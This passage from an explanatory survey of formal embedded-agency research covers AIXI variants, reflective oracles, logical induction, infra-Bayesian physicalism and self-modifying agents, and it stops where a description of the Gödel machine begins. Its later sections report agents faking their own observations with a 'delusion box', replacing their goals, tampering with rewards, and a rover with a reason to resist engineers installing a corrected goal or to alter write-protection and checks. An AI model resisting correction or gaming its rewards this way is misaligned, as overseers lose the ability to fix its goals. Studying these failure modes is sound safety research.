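1. Which environments should the learner be able to learn? Almost no program contains the learner, so testing it on all of them would be strange. Testing it only on those that do contain it requires a definition of what it means for a program to embed an algorithm, which is close to the question Chalmers asked about rocks. The set must also contain reality, and nobody should assume that present-day physics is correct, since the world once looked Newtonian.
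2. How should we score the learner in a given environment? Solomonoff's learner only predicts the next bit. An embedded learner might build a new sensor, or make its surroundings easier to predict by altering them, and it is not obvious that either should earn points. The environment can also alter the learner while we are scoring it.
3. What starting odds should the possible environments have? Simpler ones should get more, but there may be no easy way to measure the simplicity of a possible reality.

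### The anvil problem

None of AIXI's hypotheses describes the computer that AIXI runs on as the source of its actions, so AIXI cannot connect damage to that computer with the end of its own thinking. In essays from 2013 and 2014, including *Building Phenomenological Bridges* and *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI discussed how a robot controlled by an approximation of AIXI might therefore drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens, expecting to observe the result.

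Bensinger's remedy is to split each hypothesis in two. One part describes the physical world without mentioning the agent's experience. The other, a bridge hypothesis, links physical states to that experience, as in "when this memory cell holds a charge, I see white in the top left corner". The agent learns both parts and prefers pairs that are simple overall. Otherwise it could combine a trivial physics with a bridge that accounts for all its observations, just as Putnam's mappings extract a computation from a rock. If a technician swaps two camera cables, the physics stays the same and the bridge changes. If an anvil flattens the memory cell, the bridge assigns no experience to the wreckage, so the agent can predict that its observations will stop.

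One reply, that AIXI already has bridges, is correct for observations. A program on its list can simulate a physical world and output what one simulated camera records, and allowing for swapped cables makes the program only slightly longer. But AIXI's actions still enter the program from outside, so the simulated robot's circuits do not compute them.

Another reply is that AIXI can learn caution from small accidents. If it loses some reward when a pebble falls on it and more when a brick does, the simplest extrapolation is that it would lose a great deal if an anvil did. A robot trained this way would probably stay away from anvils. But it wouldn't learn about dangers that give no warning, such as a switch that cuts its power.

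A more technical reply uses the fact that some programs on AIXI's list stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. A dead agent receives no reward, so death counts as 0. An agent whose rewards range from 0 to 1 therefore avoids death, and one whose rewards range from −1 to 0 seeks it, even though subtracting 1 from every reward would not change the behavior of an agent that was sure to survive. They also prove that the agent grows more confident of its survival the longer it lives. AIXI can therefore represent its own death, but, as with the cosmic ray, it has little reason to expect death beforehand.

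In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) prefers an example in which the agent survives. A robot is cleaning up after a nuclear accident, and in some rooms radiation flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its future actions instead of predicting them, so it would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth and Hutter's patch, hardened AIXI, recalculates at every step what it meant to do earlier and attributes any discrepancy to the environment. A more general solution is for the agent to predict its own actions the way it predicts everything else.

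### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter study a variant called joint AIXI, whose programs do not receive the agent's actions as input. It applies the Solomonoff prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, where a percept is an observation together with its reward. Every program must therefore generate the agent's actions as well as the world's responses. To evaluate an action, the agent plans ahead using the percepts that this mixture of programs predicts given the history so far and that action.

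For joint AIXI, the agent's own actions are evidence about which world it is in. Suppose two programs remain, with equal weight, one describing a rich world and the other a poor one. In the rich world, the agent presses a green button 90% of the time and a red one otherwise, and every round gives a reward of 1. In the poor world, it presses green 10% of the time, and no round gives any reward. The buttons have no effect in either world, and AIXI values both buttons at 0.5. For joint AIXI, pressing green raises the probability of the rich world to 0.9, so green is worth 0.9 and red is worth 0.1. This is an example of evidential decision theory, in which an action's value depends on what it indicates about the world, whereas in causal decision theory it depends only on what the action causes.

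Joint AIXI is uncomputable, so no program on its list generates its actions, and realizability fails again. Wyeth and Hutter could not find a useful guarantee about the actions, so they assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them, and ask whether the agent can at least learn how the environment responds. They test this in a very simple environment where the action is 0 or 1, there is no observation, and the reward equals the action.

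AIXI has no difficulty with this. If the copying program is 20 bits long, AIXI's mixture gives a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰ to an endless run of correct copies, whatever the actions are, so its total error is limited. Joint AIXI has no separate copying program, because each of its programs must also produce the bits to be copied. Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that, for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's confidence in the next copy does not converge to 1. The probability it gives to the whole run of copies falls to 0.

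Normalisation fixes this. Suppose the mixture gives 0.70 to the correct copy and 0.01 to the wrong one, leaving 0.29 for programs that print nothing more. Dividing by 0.71 raises the correct copy to 0.986. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised predictions converge to certainty in every deterministic environment on AIXI's list, whatever the actions, provided the interaction never ends. Normalisation can only fix the copying game if the weight on wrong copies becomes negligible compared with the weight on right ones, so the two theorems together imply that the remaining error is the probability that the sequence is about to stop. In Martin, Everitt and Hutter's interpretation, joint AIXI learns to copy but keeps giving a substantial probability to its own death.

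Wyeth and Hutter doubt that normalisation also works for environments that involve chance, but the question is open. The negative result is also limited because it relies on an adversary to choose the actions. A harmful sequence of actions has to be uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never produce one when it chooses its own actions. But its policy is also uncomputable, so we cannot rule out that it would. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

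### Reflective oracles

A halting oracle does not put an AIXI-like agent on its own list of possible environments. The oracle makes some uncomputable agents computable, but environments can use it too, and the best agent for this larger class of environments needs a stronger oracle. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this regress with the reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle.

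Each query specifies a program, an input and a fraction *p*. The oracle answers yes if the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than *p*, and no if the probability is less than *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with fixed odds for each query.

The random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.3, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would never output 1, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output 1. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes 70% of the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 0.3, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

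The proof that a reflective oracle exists applies the same idea to all queries at once:

1. Take any table that gives the probability of a yes for every query.
2. The table determines how every program with access to the oracle behaves.
3. This behaviour determines which answers would be correct. For each query, that is yes, no or, in a tie, any odds at all.
4. The correct tables form a convex set, meaning that a blend of two correct tables is also correct. As the original table changes gradually, this set has no sudden gaps. A version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some table is one of its own correct tables.

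John Nash used Kakutani's theorem to prove that games have equilibria, and game theory is closely related to the study of these oracles. An agent who is indifferent between two moves can randomise between them, just as the oracle can in a tie.

Some programs never give an answer. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.4, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must assign a single probability to the output 1, but any number from 0.4 to 0.7 will do. Because of this freedom, the oracle does not have to reveal which programs halt, and it can be much easier to approximate than a halting oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. Roughly, the method tests partial tables of answers against longer and longer runs of the programs and discards those that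 fail.

Suppose the environments on the agent's list are all the programs with access to the oracle. The agent must choose between going left, which is worth 0.7, and going right, which is worth 0.4. It can write a program that samples possible futures and outputs 1 with probability ½ + (0.7 − 0.4)/2 = 0.65, and ask the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½. The agent does not need to know the two values. If they are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is fine. Handling exact ties, which make AIXI so hard to compute, therefore takes only a single query. The agent is itself such a program, and so is any world made up of an ordinary environment and one or more of these agents. These worlds are therefore on the list with positive weight, which restores realizability.

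Realizability guarantees good predictions along the path the agent takes, but an agent that stops exploring may still act badly. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein address this with Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random according to the current weights and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. They prove that such agents converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any unknown computable environment they share.

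Wyeth and Hutter consider the reflective version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. Its computability is also better than anything proved for exact AIXI. Their main objection is that it still has unlimited computation, so it doesn't model an agent smaller than its world. Meulemans and colleagues add that all the agents must use the same oracle, which means much of the agents' agreement is arranged beforehand. Two laboratories building approximations separately could end up with different oracles, because the definition leaves many of the oracle's answers open.

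### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt and colleagues, including Hutter, introduced Self-AIXI in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* in 2023. The agent has one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another about the policy it is following. It chooses the action that looks best assuming that it will afterwards behave as its policy mixture predicts. This action is often a slight improvement on its predicted behaviour. As these improvements accumulate in its history, the policy mixture learns to predict them, and the agent can then improve on them.

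Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under certain assumptions, two of which are crucial. First, the agent's real policy must be among the policies it considers. Second, its predicted behaviour must not become much worse, relative to the best possible, after an action that it would not normally take. The paper does not provide a list of policies that satisfies the first assumption, but reflective oracles provide one.

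The assumption about unusual actions is more of a problem. Wyeth illustrates it with an agent on an island that wants to reach another island. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose that staying is worth 0.5, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent predicts a probability of only 0.4 that it would swim, it values jumping in at 0.4, so it stays where it is and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI would plan the whole journey and jump.

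Meulemans and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can be permanent. For any fixed number of planning steps, there is a computable environment and a universal computer for which the agent never converges to the best response to its own beliefs, even though its hypotheses include the truth. This disproves a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that the assumption holds for all reasonable lists of hypotheses. The proof relies on a specially chosen universal computer, so it does not show how common such failures are. Kim and Lee's random exploration avoids the problem but introduces risks.

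Wyeth argues that an agent must be able to doubt itself to learn that its actions can go wrong. His proposal, self-reflective AIXI, predicts the joint sequence of actions and percepts with a reflective oracle and plans one step ahead. In the radioactive rooms, it can learn that what it does may differ from what it chose. If every action has some fixed chance of occurring at each step, its estimates of each action's value become accurate, including the effect of the radiation. Wyeth also tried to prove that enough trust in itself makes the agent nearly optimal, but he has since marked the theorem as broken because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it does not take.

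### Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence

Meulemans and colleagues combine joint prediction with an oracle. Each of their agents has a single mixture of hypotheses about universes, and each universe generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. Unlike Self-AIXI, these agents can treat their own choices as evidence about other agents.

In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the agent's best choice depends on whether it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own. Two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its victim gets 0. If we hold the copy's choice fixed, defecting is always better by 1. But suppose the agent believes that the copy will make the same choice as it does with probability *c*. Cooperating is then worth 2*c*, and defecting is worth *c* + 3(1 − *c*), so the agent should cooperate whenever *c* is above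 3/4.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple universes makes such beliefs natural. If the agent's program is 1,000 bits long and another agent runs a copy of it, a universe containing both takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe. With two unrelated programs of that length, it would take about 2,000. The universe with the copy therefore gets roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight it would have if the prior treated the two agents as independent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any universal computer, the Solomonoff prior links agents and environments in this way, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong.

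The convergence theorem assumes that the agent gives positive weight to the actual universe, including the agent's own policy. The agent's predictions of its actions and percepts then converge to the true probabilities. The assumption can be satisfied if all the agents have the same reflective oracle, because the universes containing them are then provably on their own list of possible universes.

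The reflective universal inductor is an alternative to a reflective oracle. Its own oracle answers questions about the mixture's prediction, such as whether the next bit is a 1 with a probability greater than 0.8, instead of questions about individual programs. The mixture averages over programs that can use the same oracle, and another existence proof shows that consistent answers are possible. Programs that run forever without output add nothing to these predictions, as in Solomonoff's original method, whereas a reflective oracle may assign their weight arbitrarily. However, all the agents must have the same prior, and each can make only a limited number of queries per action, so they cannot plan over an infinite future. They can look a finite number of steps ahead and calculate the values approximately.

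If the agents look further and further ahead and their errors shrink to zero, they converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this state, each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to the other agents' choices.

The main weakness of this result is that these beliefs can be wrong about actions nobody takes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy a best response. Treating actions as evidence could make this worse. Like the agent with the red button, an agent might regard any departure from its routine as a sign that it lives in a poor universe, and so never collect the evidence that would correct this belief.

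Researchers also disagree somewhat about how much difference a single mixture makes. Wyeth shows that, with a reflective oracle, the joint mixture and the product of Self-AIXI's two mixtures give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. So Self-AIXI can learn that its actions are related to its environment, and a joint learner can learn that the two are unrelated. This is a good argument that the choice hardly matters over long histories, where a constant factor has little effect. But the factor could decide a game that the agent plays only once, such as the dilemma with the copy.

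The model makes some progress on the anvil problem because a universe can stop, and a special symbol then represents the end of everything in it, including the agent. However, the universe must still alternate between producing actions and percepts, so Soares's question of how to recognise an agent in a world without this alternation remains unanswered.

### Logical induction

Oracles provide answers that no real agent has time to compute. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Soares, Taylor and two colleagues, 2016) introduced a way for an agent to assign probabilities to such answers while it is still working on them. For example, a machine with a deadline might need to bet on the trillionth digit of π before it can calculate the digit. Solomonoff's predictor does not need such probabilities because it can run every program.

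"Logical Induction" describes an agent's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time, which means their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of trading days. A slower process gradually proves statements, which determines what the shares are worth. If a statement and its negation cost 80 cents together, a trader can buy both and make a sure profit of 20 cents. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

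Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices. The program simulates more and more traders, gives each a limited budget, and uses a fixed-point theorem to find prices at which the traders together gain almost nothing. If no fast method can predict certain digits of π better than chance, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. The market can also price statements about itself. The price of "today's price of this statement is below 30 cents" approaches 30 cents, much as the reflective oracle answers at random when a program contradicts it.

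These guarantees hold only in the long run. On any particular day the prices may be very bad, and there is no general way to tell when they have become reliable. Wyeth complains that current proposals for this sort of uncertainty can outdo every polynomial-time method but take exponential time themselves. Logical induction also does not solve the five-and-ten problem. If the agent always takes the $5, a bet on what would have happened if it had taken the $10 never pays out, so traders cannot correct the price.

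### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) weakens realizability and removes the boundary between agent and world. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, a theory she developed with Alexander Appel in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across the set. One hypothesis might be that a coin's chance of heads is always between 40% and 60%, and may vary in any way within that range. A bet that pays $1 on heads is then worth 40 cents. A hypothesis can also be "the reward copies the action", with no claim about the rest of the world. The agent can learn this regularity even if it could never simulate the whole world.

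Physicalism adds an account of where the agent is. The agent has joint beliefs about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. An operation called the bridge transform uses these beliefs to derive which computations the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a computation if the universe's physical state would have been different had the computation's output been different. For example, a calculator that shows 391 is running 17 × 23, because a different product would have changed the display. This criterion, like Chalmers's reply to Putnam, depends on what would have happened as well as on what did. The agent's goal is defined in terms of which computations run and their results, and its own program is one of those computations. It can therefore locate itself without a special input channel or a separate bridge hypothesis, and it can recognise an anvil as something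 that stops its program from running.

The main objection is that the theory allows only goals that satisfy a monotonicity condition, under which running an additional computation can never make things worse. An agent with such goals could not prefer a universe without a suffering mind to an otherwise identical universe with one, which rules out values that many people hold. Wyeth finds infra-Bayesianism increasingly promising, but he suspects that designing algorithms one by one, each with its own guarantee, may not produce a general model of very capable agents, because those agents might have taken the same approach further than the theorists who study them.

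### Which of these agents could run

None of the ideal agents based on AIXI can run exactly as defined. Reflective AIXI comes closest, because its oracle is limit-computable, but an early answer may be badly wrong. A logical inductor is an ordinary program that anyone could write and start today, but it is far too slow to be useful. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) contains infra-Bayesian algorithms with proven bounds for simple repeated choices, but the physicalist version of infra-Bayesianism has no practical algorithm.

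Meulemans and colleagues compare their theory to neural networks trained to predict an agent's own actions along with its observations. Such a network avoids an endless loop of agents predicting one another because each prediction takes a fixed amount of computation. However, it learns from batches of separate episodes rather than by exact Bayesian updating over a single life, and any real approximation will probably lack the grain of truth that the theorems require. Meulemans and colleagues do not know whether prediction would then get slightly worse or break down.

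## Which changes to itself a formal agent would choose

An agent that learns about itself may discover that its own program is one of the things it can change. AIXI's equation cannot express such a change, because an action affects only the environment. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, follow Orseau and Ring in giving every action two parts:

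$$a_t=(\check a_t,\ \pi_{t+1})$$

Here *ǎₜ* is the outward act, such as moving a chess piece, and πₜ₊₁ is the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that never modifies itself picks πₜ₊₁ = πₜ every time. Strictly, the action contains a name for the next policy, such as the text of a program. A policy assigns an action to every possible history, so there are more policies than actions, and each action contains only one name. Some policies therefore have no name, and the agent cannot choose them.

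Learning does not count as self-modification in this model, because a program that updates its estimates after every reward still follows one fixed rule from histories to actions. A robot that patches its code does change the rule. So does a Mars rover that hits a rock and damages its computer, so the model treats changes to hardware as changes to the future policy. An agent may also change its goal, which affects its policy indirectly because its future self will pursue the new goal. Changes to memory leave the rule alone but alter the history it works from. Everitt and colleagues consider only changes that the agent makes, while Orseau and Ring also include changes caused by the environment.

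Changes that only improve speed are hard to represent. In this model, as in AIXI's, the environment stays still until the agent acts, so a successor that finds the same action in half the time is worth no more than the original. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers instead use a synchronous framework, in which the environment keeps running while the agent computes, and score an action by the probability that the agent will survive to the end of time if it takes that action.

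### The Simpleton Gambit

Orseau and Ring studied agents that can rewrite themselves in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011). The environment can read the agent's code but cannot change it. This access lets the environment offer a deal they call the Simpleton Gambit. The agent gets more reward than it could earn in any other way if it first turns itself into a program that always takes the same default action.

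Suppose an agent normally earns 0.7 per round, and the deal pays 1 per round forever. An agent that maximises reward accepts, and by its own standard it is right to. If it thinks the offer is genuine with probability 0.8, and that as a simpleton it would earn nothing if the offer were false, accepting is worth 0.8 per round. That is still more than 0.7, so it accepts. If the offer is false, the agent can no longer do anything about it. As the LessWrong wiki's *Simpleton Gambit* points out, an agent that accepts by mistake ends up with a very low payoff.

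AIXI cannot make this mistake because it cannot change itself. An agent that can rewrite itself into something that no longer pursues its goal can, in effect, die. Orseau and Ring call such agents mortal.

### Agents whose code the world can rewrite

The danger increases when the environment can write to the agent's code as well as read it. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, ask what four types of agent would do in this situation if they had a "delusion box", which lets them replace their observations with whatever they like.

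For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its code matches the original and 0 otherwise. This agent can become very timid. In one environment, action 0 deletes its code for one step and then restores it. After enough experience, the agent never takes action 0 again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes safe.

- The *reinforcement-learning* agent seeks reward, and uses the box to set its reward to 1. It can then lose reward only by losing its code. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the one alternative to the agent's program is a simpleton whose reward is always 0. The agent then gets 1 exactly when its code is intact, so its utility function is that of the survival agent. If it knows its environment, it will behave in exactly the same way.
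- The *goal-seeking* agent wants to observe something in particular, and can use the box to fake that observation. But the fake replaces its view of the world, where it may need to watch for threats. It might first find a safe place by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. It might also pursue the real goal, if that is not too dangerous.
- The *prediction-seeking* agent gets utility for each correct prediction, so it feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict. This also makes it blind. To protect its code it needs information about the world, but new information brings errors of prediction.
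- The *knowledge-seeking* agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. The box is no use to it, because observations that it wrote itself tell it nothing. It still has to protect its code in order to go on choosing informative actions, which makes it more cautious, but survival alone does not satisfy it.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their results support the narrower claim that it would do what its utility function was meant to make it do. People usually want a machine to do something other than learn, and nothing in this utility function makes the agent avoid harmful experiments. The results are also less firm than those of the later papers, since most are "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. The exact match between the reward-seeker and the survival agent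 depends on the box and on there being only one alternative program.

### Memory that the world can edit

An agent whose code is safe may still act on false memories. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) studies agents whose memory of past actions and observations is whatever the environment last wrote. Such an agent can check its memory only by running its own policy on the recorded observations and seeing whether it would have taken the recorded actions. If an agent in the coin-guessing game always guesses two heads after seeing two heads, but its memory shows two heads followed by a guess of one, something has altered the memory.

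A record that passes this check can still be false. For instance, the environment can let the record grow by ten steps, delete the last five, change the final observation in what remains, and continue from there. The agent then acts on the shortened record, so the actions in it always match the policy. The environment can repeat this forever, so the number of alterations grows in proportion to time.

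A reliable clock would expose this trick, because the record would be too short for the time elapsed. Orseau and Ring argue that the environment can still fool some agents that have a clock. A reward-seeking agent may stop exploring and settle into behaviour that a program can predict. An environment that can predict the agent can write a false history with the right length and the right actions. It can also alternate between two histories, one in which every observation was 0 and one in which every observation was 1. The prediction-seeking agent can be fooled in the same way. They argue that no environment can keep predicting the knowledge-seeking agent, so an environment can make only a finite number of changes without being detected. However, they note that an environment might be able to turn a genuine record into a convincing false one without predicting anything.

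Encryption does not generally help either, because the agent can encrypt its memory only if the environment gives it a way to write there.

Random behaviour helps in some of these environments. In the earlier example where every deterministic agent gets no reward, the environment repeatedly returns the agent to the same memory. A deterministic agent responds the same way each time, but the environment rewards only a different response.

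An agent that knows its memory might be false has to work out which environments are likely to have produced that memory. It does not know how many steps have passed, and its past actions depended on earlier memories that it no longer has. To reconstruct those actions, it would have to simulate its earlier selves, which faced the same uncertainty. Orseau and Ring avoid this regress by averaging over every sequence of actions the agent could have taken. This gives a definite answer, but they suspect there may be no uniquely correct way to assign such probabilities.

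An editable world can also serve as memory. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) proves that certain observations, which it calls artifacts, reduce the information an agent needs to represent its history. In its experiments, agents that could see spatial paths needed less memory to learn a good policy. This matters for a machine with little memory, but the machine then relies on records that something else could erase or forge.

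### Three ways to value a changed future

An agent that can change its goal can calculate the value of the change in more than one way. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an intelligent system will try to preserve its goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if the system keeps pursuing it. Everitt and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem and identify cases where the argument fails.

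Their example is a capable program that plays chess through a text interface and earns reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the program uses the command depends on how it values the future:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & E\,[\,u_{t+1}(h)+\gamma V^{\pi}(h)\,]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & E\,[\,u_{t}(h)+\gamma V^{\pi}(h)\,]\\
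\text{realistic:}\quad & E\,[\,u_{t}(h)+\gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}(h)\,]
\end{aligned}$$

In these formulas, *h* is the history after the next observation, *u* is the agent's goal at the step given by its subscript, γ is a discount factor below 1 that reduces the weight of later steps, and *V* is the value of those steps. The hedonistic agent judges each step by the goal it will have just after that step. The ignorant agent uses its present goal throughout, but assumes that its present policy π will choose all its future actions, even if it modifies itself. The realistic agent also uses its present goal, but predicts its future actions from the policy it is about to install.

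Suppose a rover has ten rounds left, all counting equally, and its utility measures the samples it collects. It normally earns 0.5 per round. It can choose among three actions, and then makes no further changes.

- It can drive round a field of rocks and earn 0.5 in this round and every later one.
- It can drive straight across the rocks and earn 0.6 in this round. The jolts will damage its computer, so that it earns only 0.1 per round from then on.
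- It can spend the round replacing its goal with one that gives every history a utility of 1. It will then collect nothing in this round or later.

| Action | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive round the rocks | 5.0 | 5.0 | **5.0** |
| Drive across the rocks | 5.1 | **5.1** | 1.5 |
| Replace the goal | **10.0** | 4.5 | 0 |

The hedonistic rover replaces its goal. The ignorant rover drives across the rocks because it expects to earn 0.5 per round afterwards, as if its computer would still be intact. Only the realistic rover drives around them. Measured by the original goal, the hedonistic rover will earn 0, the ignorant rover 1.5 and the realistic rover 5.

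The ignorant rover makes the same mistake as AIXI in the radioactive rooms. Everitt and colleagues say that agents designed with a Cartesian boundary are typically ignorant in this way. In their model, an agent can pair any outward action with any successor. An ignorant agent is then indifferent between a good successor and a broken one, so it may damage itself by accident.

*Universal agents and utility functions* considers another option, an agent that judges its whole history by the goal it will have at the end. A rover built this way would also replace its goal, because the new goal gives all ten rounds the maximum score.

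### Why a realistic agent keeps its goal

Everitt and colleagues prove that if the initial policy is optimal by the realistic valuation, every policy the agent later installs will act just as well by the original goal. They start with an optimal policy that is choosing its successor. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so a successor that acted worse after even one of them would have a lower expected value than the original policy. An optimal policy would therefore not choose it. The chosen successor must also be optimal, and the same reasoning applies when it chooses its own successor.

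The agent may still make harmless changes to itself, such as switching to a shorter program with the same behaviour. Its successor may also contain terrible instructions for situations it will never reach. Hibbard had already shown that some optimal policy does not modify itself, but this is also true of ignorant agents. The new theorem is stronger because it covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

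The theorem assumes "modification-independence", which means that utility and observations depend on the agent's outward acts but not on what it does to its own program. The Simpleton Gambit breaks this assumption because the environment reads the agent's program and rewards the agent for becoming a simpleton. The gambit is therefore not a counterexample, even though Orseau and Ring's agents use a valuation equivalent to the realistic one. Omega's trade in Botworld also breaks the assumption, since Omega rewards only a robot whose memory contains the right code. The theorem therefore does not cover agents whose programs others can inspect.

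The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and Everitt and colleagues call for a version in which the agent has to learn this. The theorem does not rule out the chess program tampering with the board to get its reward, because doing so would not change its utility function.

Even where the theorem holds, designers may not like the result. If the rover's engineers find that it has been collecting worthless rocks, they will want to install a new goal. Judged by the old goal, a rover with the new one might earn only 0.1 per round instead of 0.5, so the rover has a reason to resist. An agent whose goal is supposed to improve as it learns has a similar reason to stop learning. Random exploration usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent that started with an exploration rule like AIQI's might remove it. Under the theorem, the agent preserves whatever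 goal it starts with, and Everitt and colleagues assume that this is the one the designers wanted.

### When the agent is slightly imperfect

The theorem requires an agent that always finds the best action, which no real machine does. One might hope that an agent that is nearly perfect would do nearly as well. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same model to show that this depends on the kind of imperfection. They consider four:

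- Its decisions may fall short of the best available, by an expected total of up to ε.
- Its utility function may differ from the correct one by up to ε per step.
- Its probabilities for the next observation may be wrong by up to ε.
- It may discount the future too heavily.

The following table gives the worst case for an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, which makes the largest possible total utility 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. In the last row, the correct discount factor is 0.99, so the largest possible total is 100.

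| Imperfection | Largest loss from a given step onwards | Grows over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect decisions | 0.01 at step 1, about 1 at step 45, all 10 by step 67 | exponentially |
| Wrong utility function | 0.2 of 10 | no |
| Wrong beliefs | about 1.65 of 10 | no |
| Too much discounting | about 87 of 100 | no |

These figures are upper limits, and Tětek and colleagues prove that some agents come within a constant factor of them.

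The exponential growth comes from discounting. The bound on a self-modifying agent's decisions applies at the start, when a loss *t* − 1 steps later has only γ to the power *t* − 1 times its full weight. At step 45 this is about 0.01. A first decision that installs a successor which will lose 1 unit from step 45 onwards therefore costs about 0.01 now, and an agent with ε = 0.01 may make it. In general the loss at step *t* can reach

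$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Making the error ε ten times smaller does not help much, since the loss then takes only about 22 more steps to reach the same size. A discount factor closer to 1 helps more. At 0.99, the loss takes more than 900 steps to reach its maximum.

The successor may also fail early but rarely. In an example close to one that Tětek and colleagues give, a warning light comes on in the first round with probability 0.001. If it does, the successor takes the wrong action forever and loses 9 units. Otherwise, the successor behaves perfectly. The expected loss is 0.009, which is within the permitted error, even though the outcome is a disaster whenever the light comes on.

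The other three imperfections do not have this effect, because a version of Everitt's theorem still applies to an agent that optimises perfectly. The agent has a slightly wrong idea of what is good or true, but it will not install a successor that does worse by that idea. Self-modification therefore does not increase the loss, although the loss can still be very large. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 prefers seven rounds of full utility followed by nothing to seven rounds of nothing followed by full utility forever. Under the correct factor of 0.99, the first option is worth about 7 and the second about 93.

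Tětek and colleagues accept the objection that an agent with imperfect decisions has done nothing wrong by its own standard, since its loss as seen from the start is never more than ε. But the loss matters if the designers care about the distant future and introduced discounting only to make the calculation manageable, which Tětek and colleagues think is likely. Their result covers the worst case, and they say that not every such agent will do so badly. It also assumes that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody corrects it. Errors that vary at random and are usually small would need a separate analysis.

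Despite these limits, the result undermines a common argument from ideal agents to real ones. A perfect realistic agent needs no rule against damaging its goal, because it would never choose to do so. Engineers who leave the rule out of an approximation for this reason are relying on a step of the proof that no longer holds. In the proof, the agent rejects any successor that is even slightly worse, but an imperfect agent may accept one that looks only slightly worse today.

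The formula suggests reapplying the limit on errors to each successor when it takes over. If every version of the agent is within 0.01 of the best available from its own first step, the loss at that step can never exceed 0.01. Something has to check that each successor meets this limit. Tětek and colleagues wonder whether an agent that knew about its own imperfection would be more reluctant to modify itself, but they note that its reasoning about this would be subject to the same error. A check by engineers or a separate program would not depend on the agent's judgement. Engineers could also store the agent's program where the agent cannot write to it, though this would also prevent useful changes such as faster code. In Orseau and Ring's model, the write protection and the checking program are parts of the world, so the agent may be able to alter them too.

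## How an agent can trust its rewritten self: proofs and tests

An agent can check each rewritten version of itself by proving that it will do better or by testing whether it does. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a machine that relies on proof. It starts with an ordinary program and may rewrite any part of it, including the part that looks for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Nobody has built a full version. Several systems built since 2025 are named after it but use a test instead of a proof.

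### The Gödel machine

The machine has a single life, and every operation, including the search for proofs, uses up some of it. Its initial software has two parts that share the processor. One deals with the environment and can be any existing method, even a poor one. The other is the proof searcher, which reasons from axioms that the designers install. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, whatever the designers know or assume about the environment, and the goal, such as the expected total reward until the end of the machine's life. A program can contain its own description without circularity, just as some programs can print their own text.

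The machine then works as follows:

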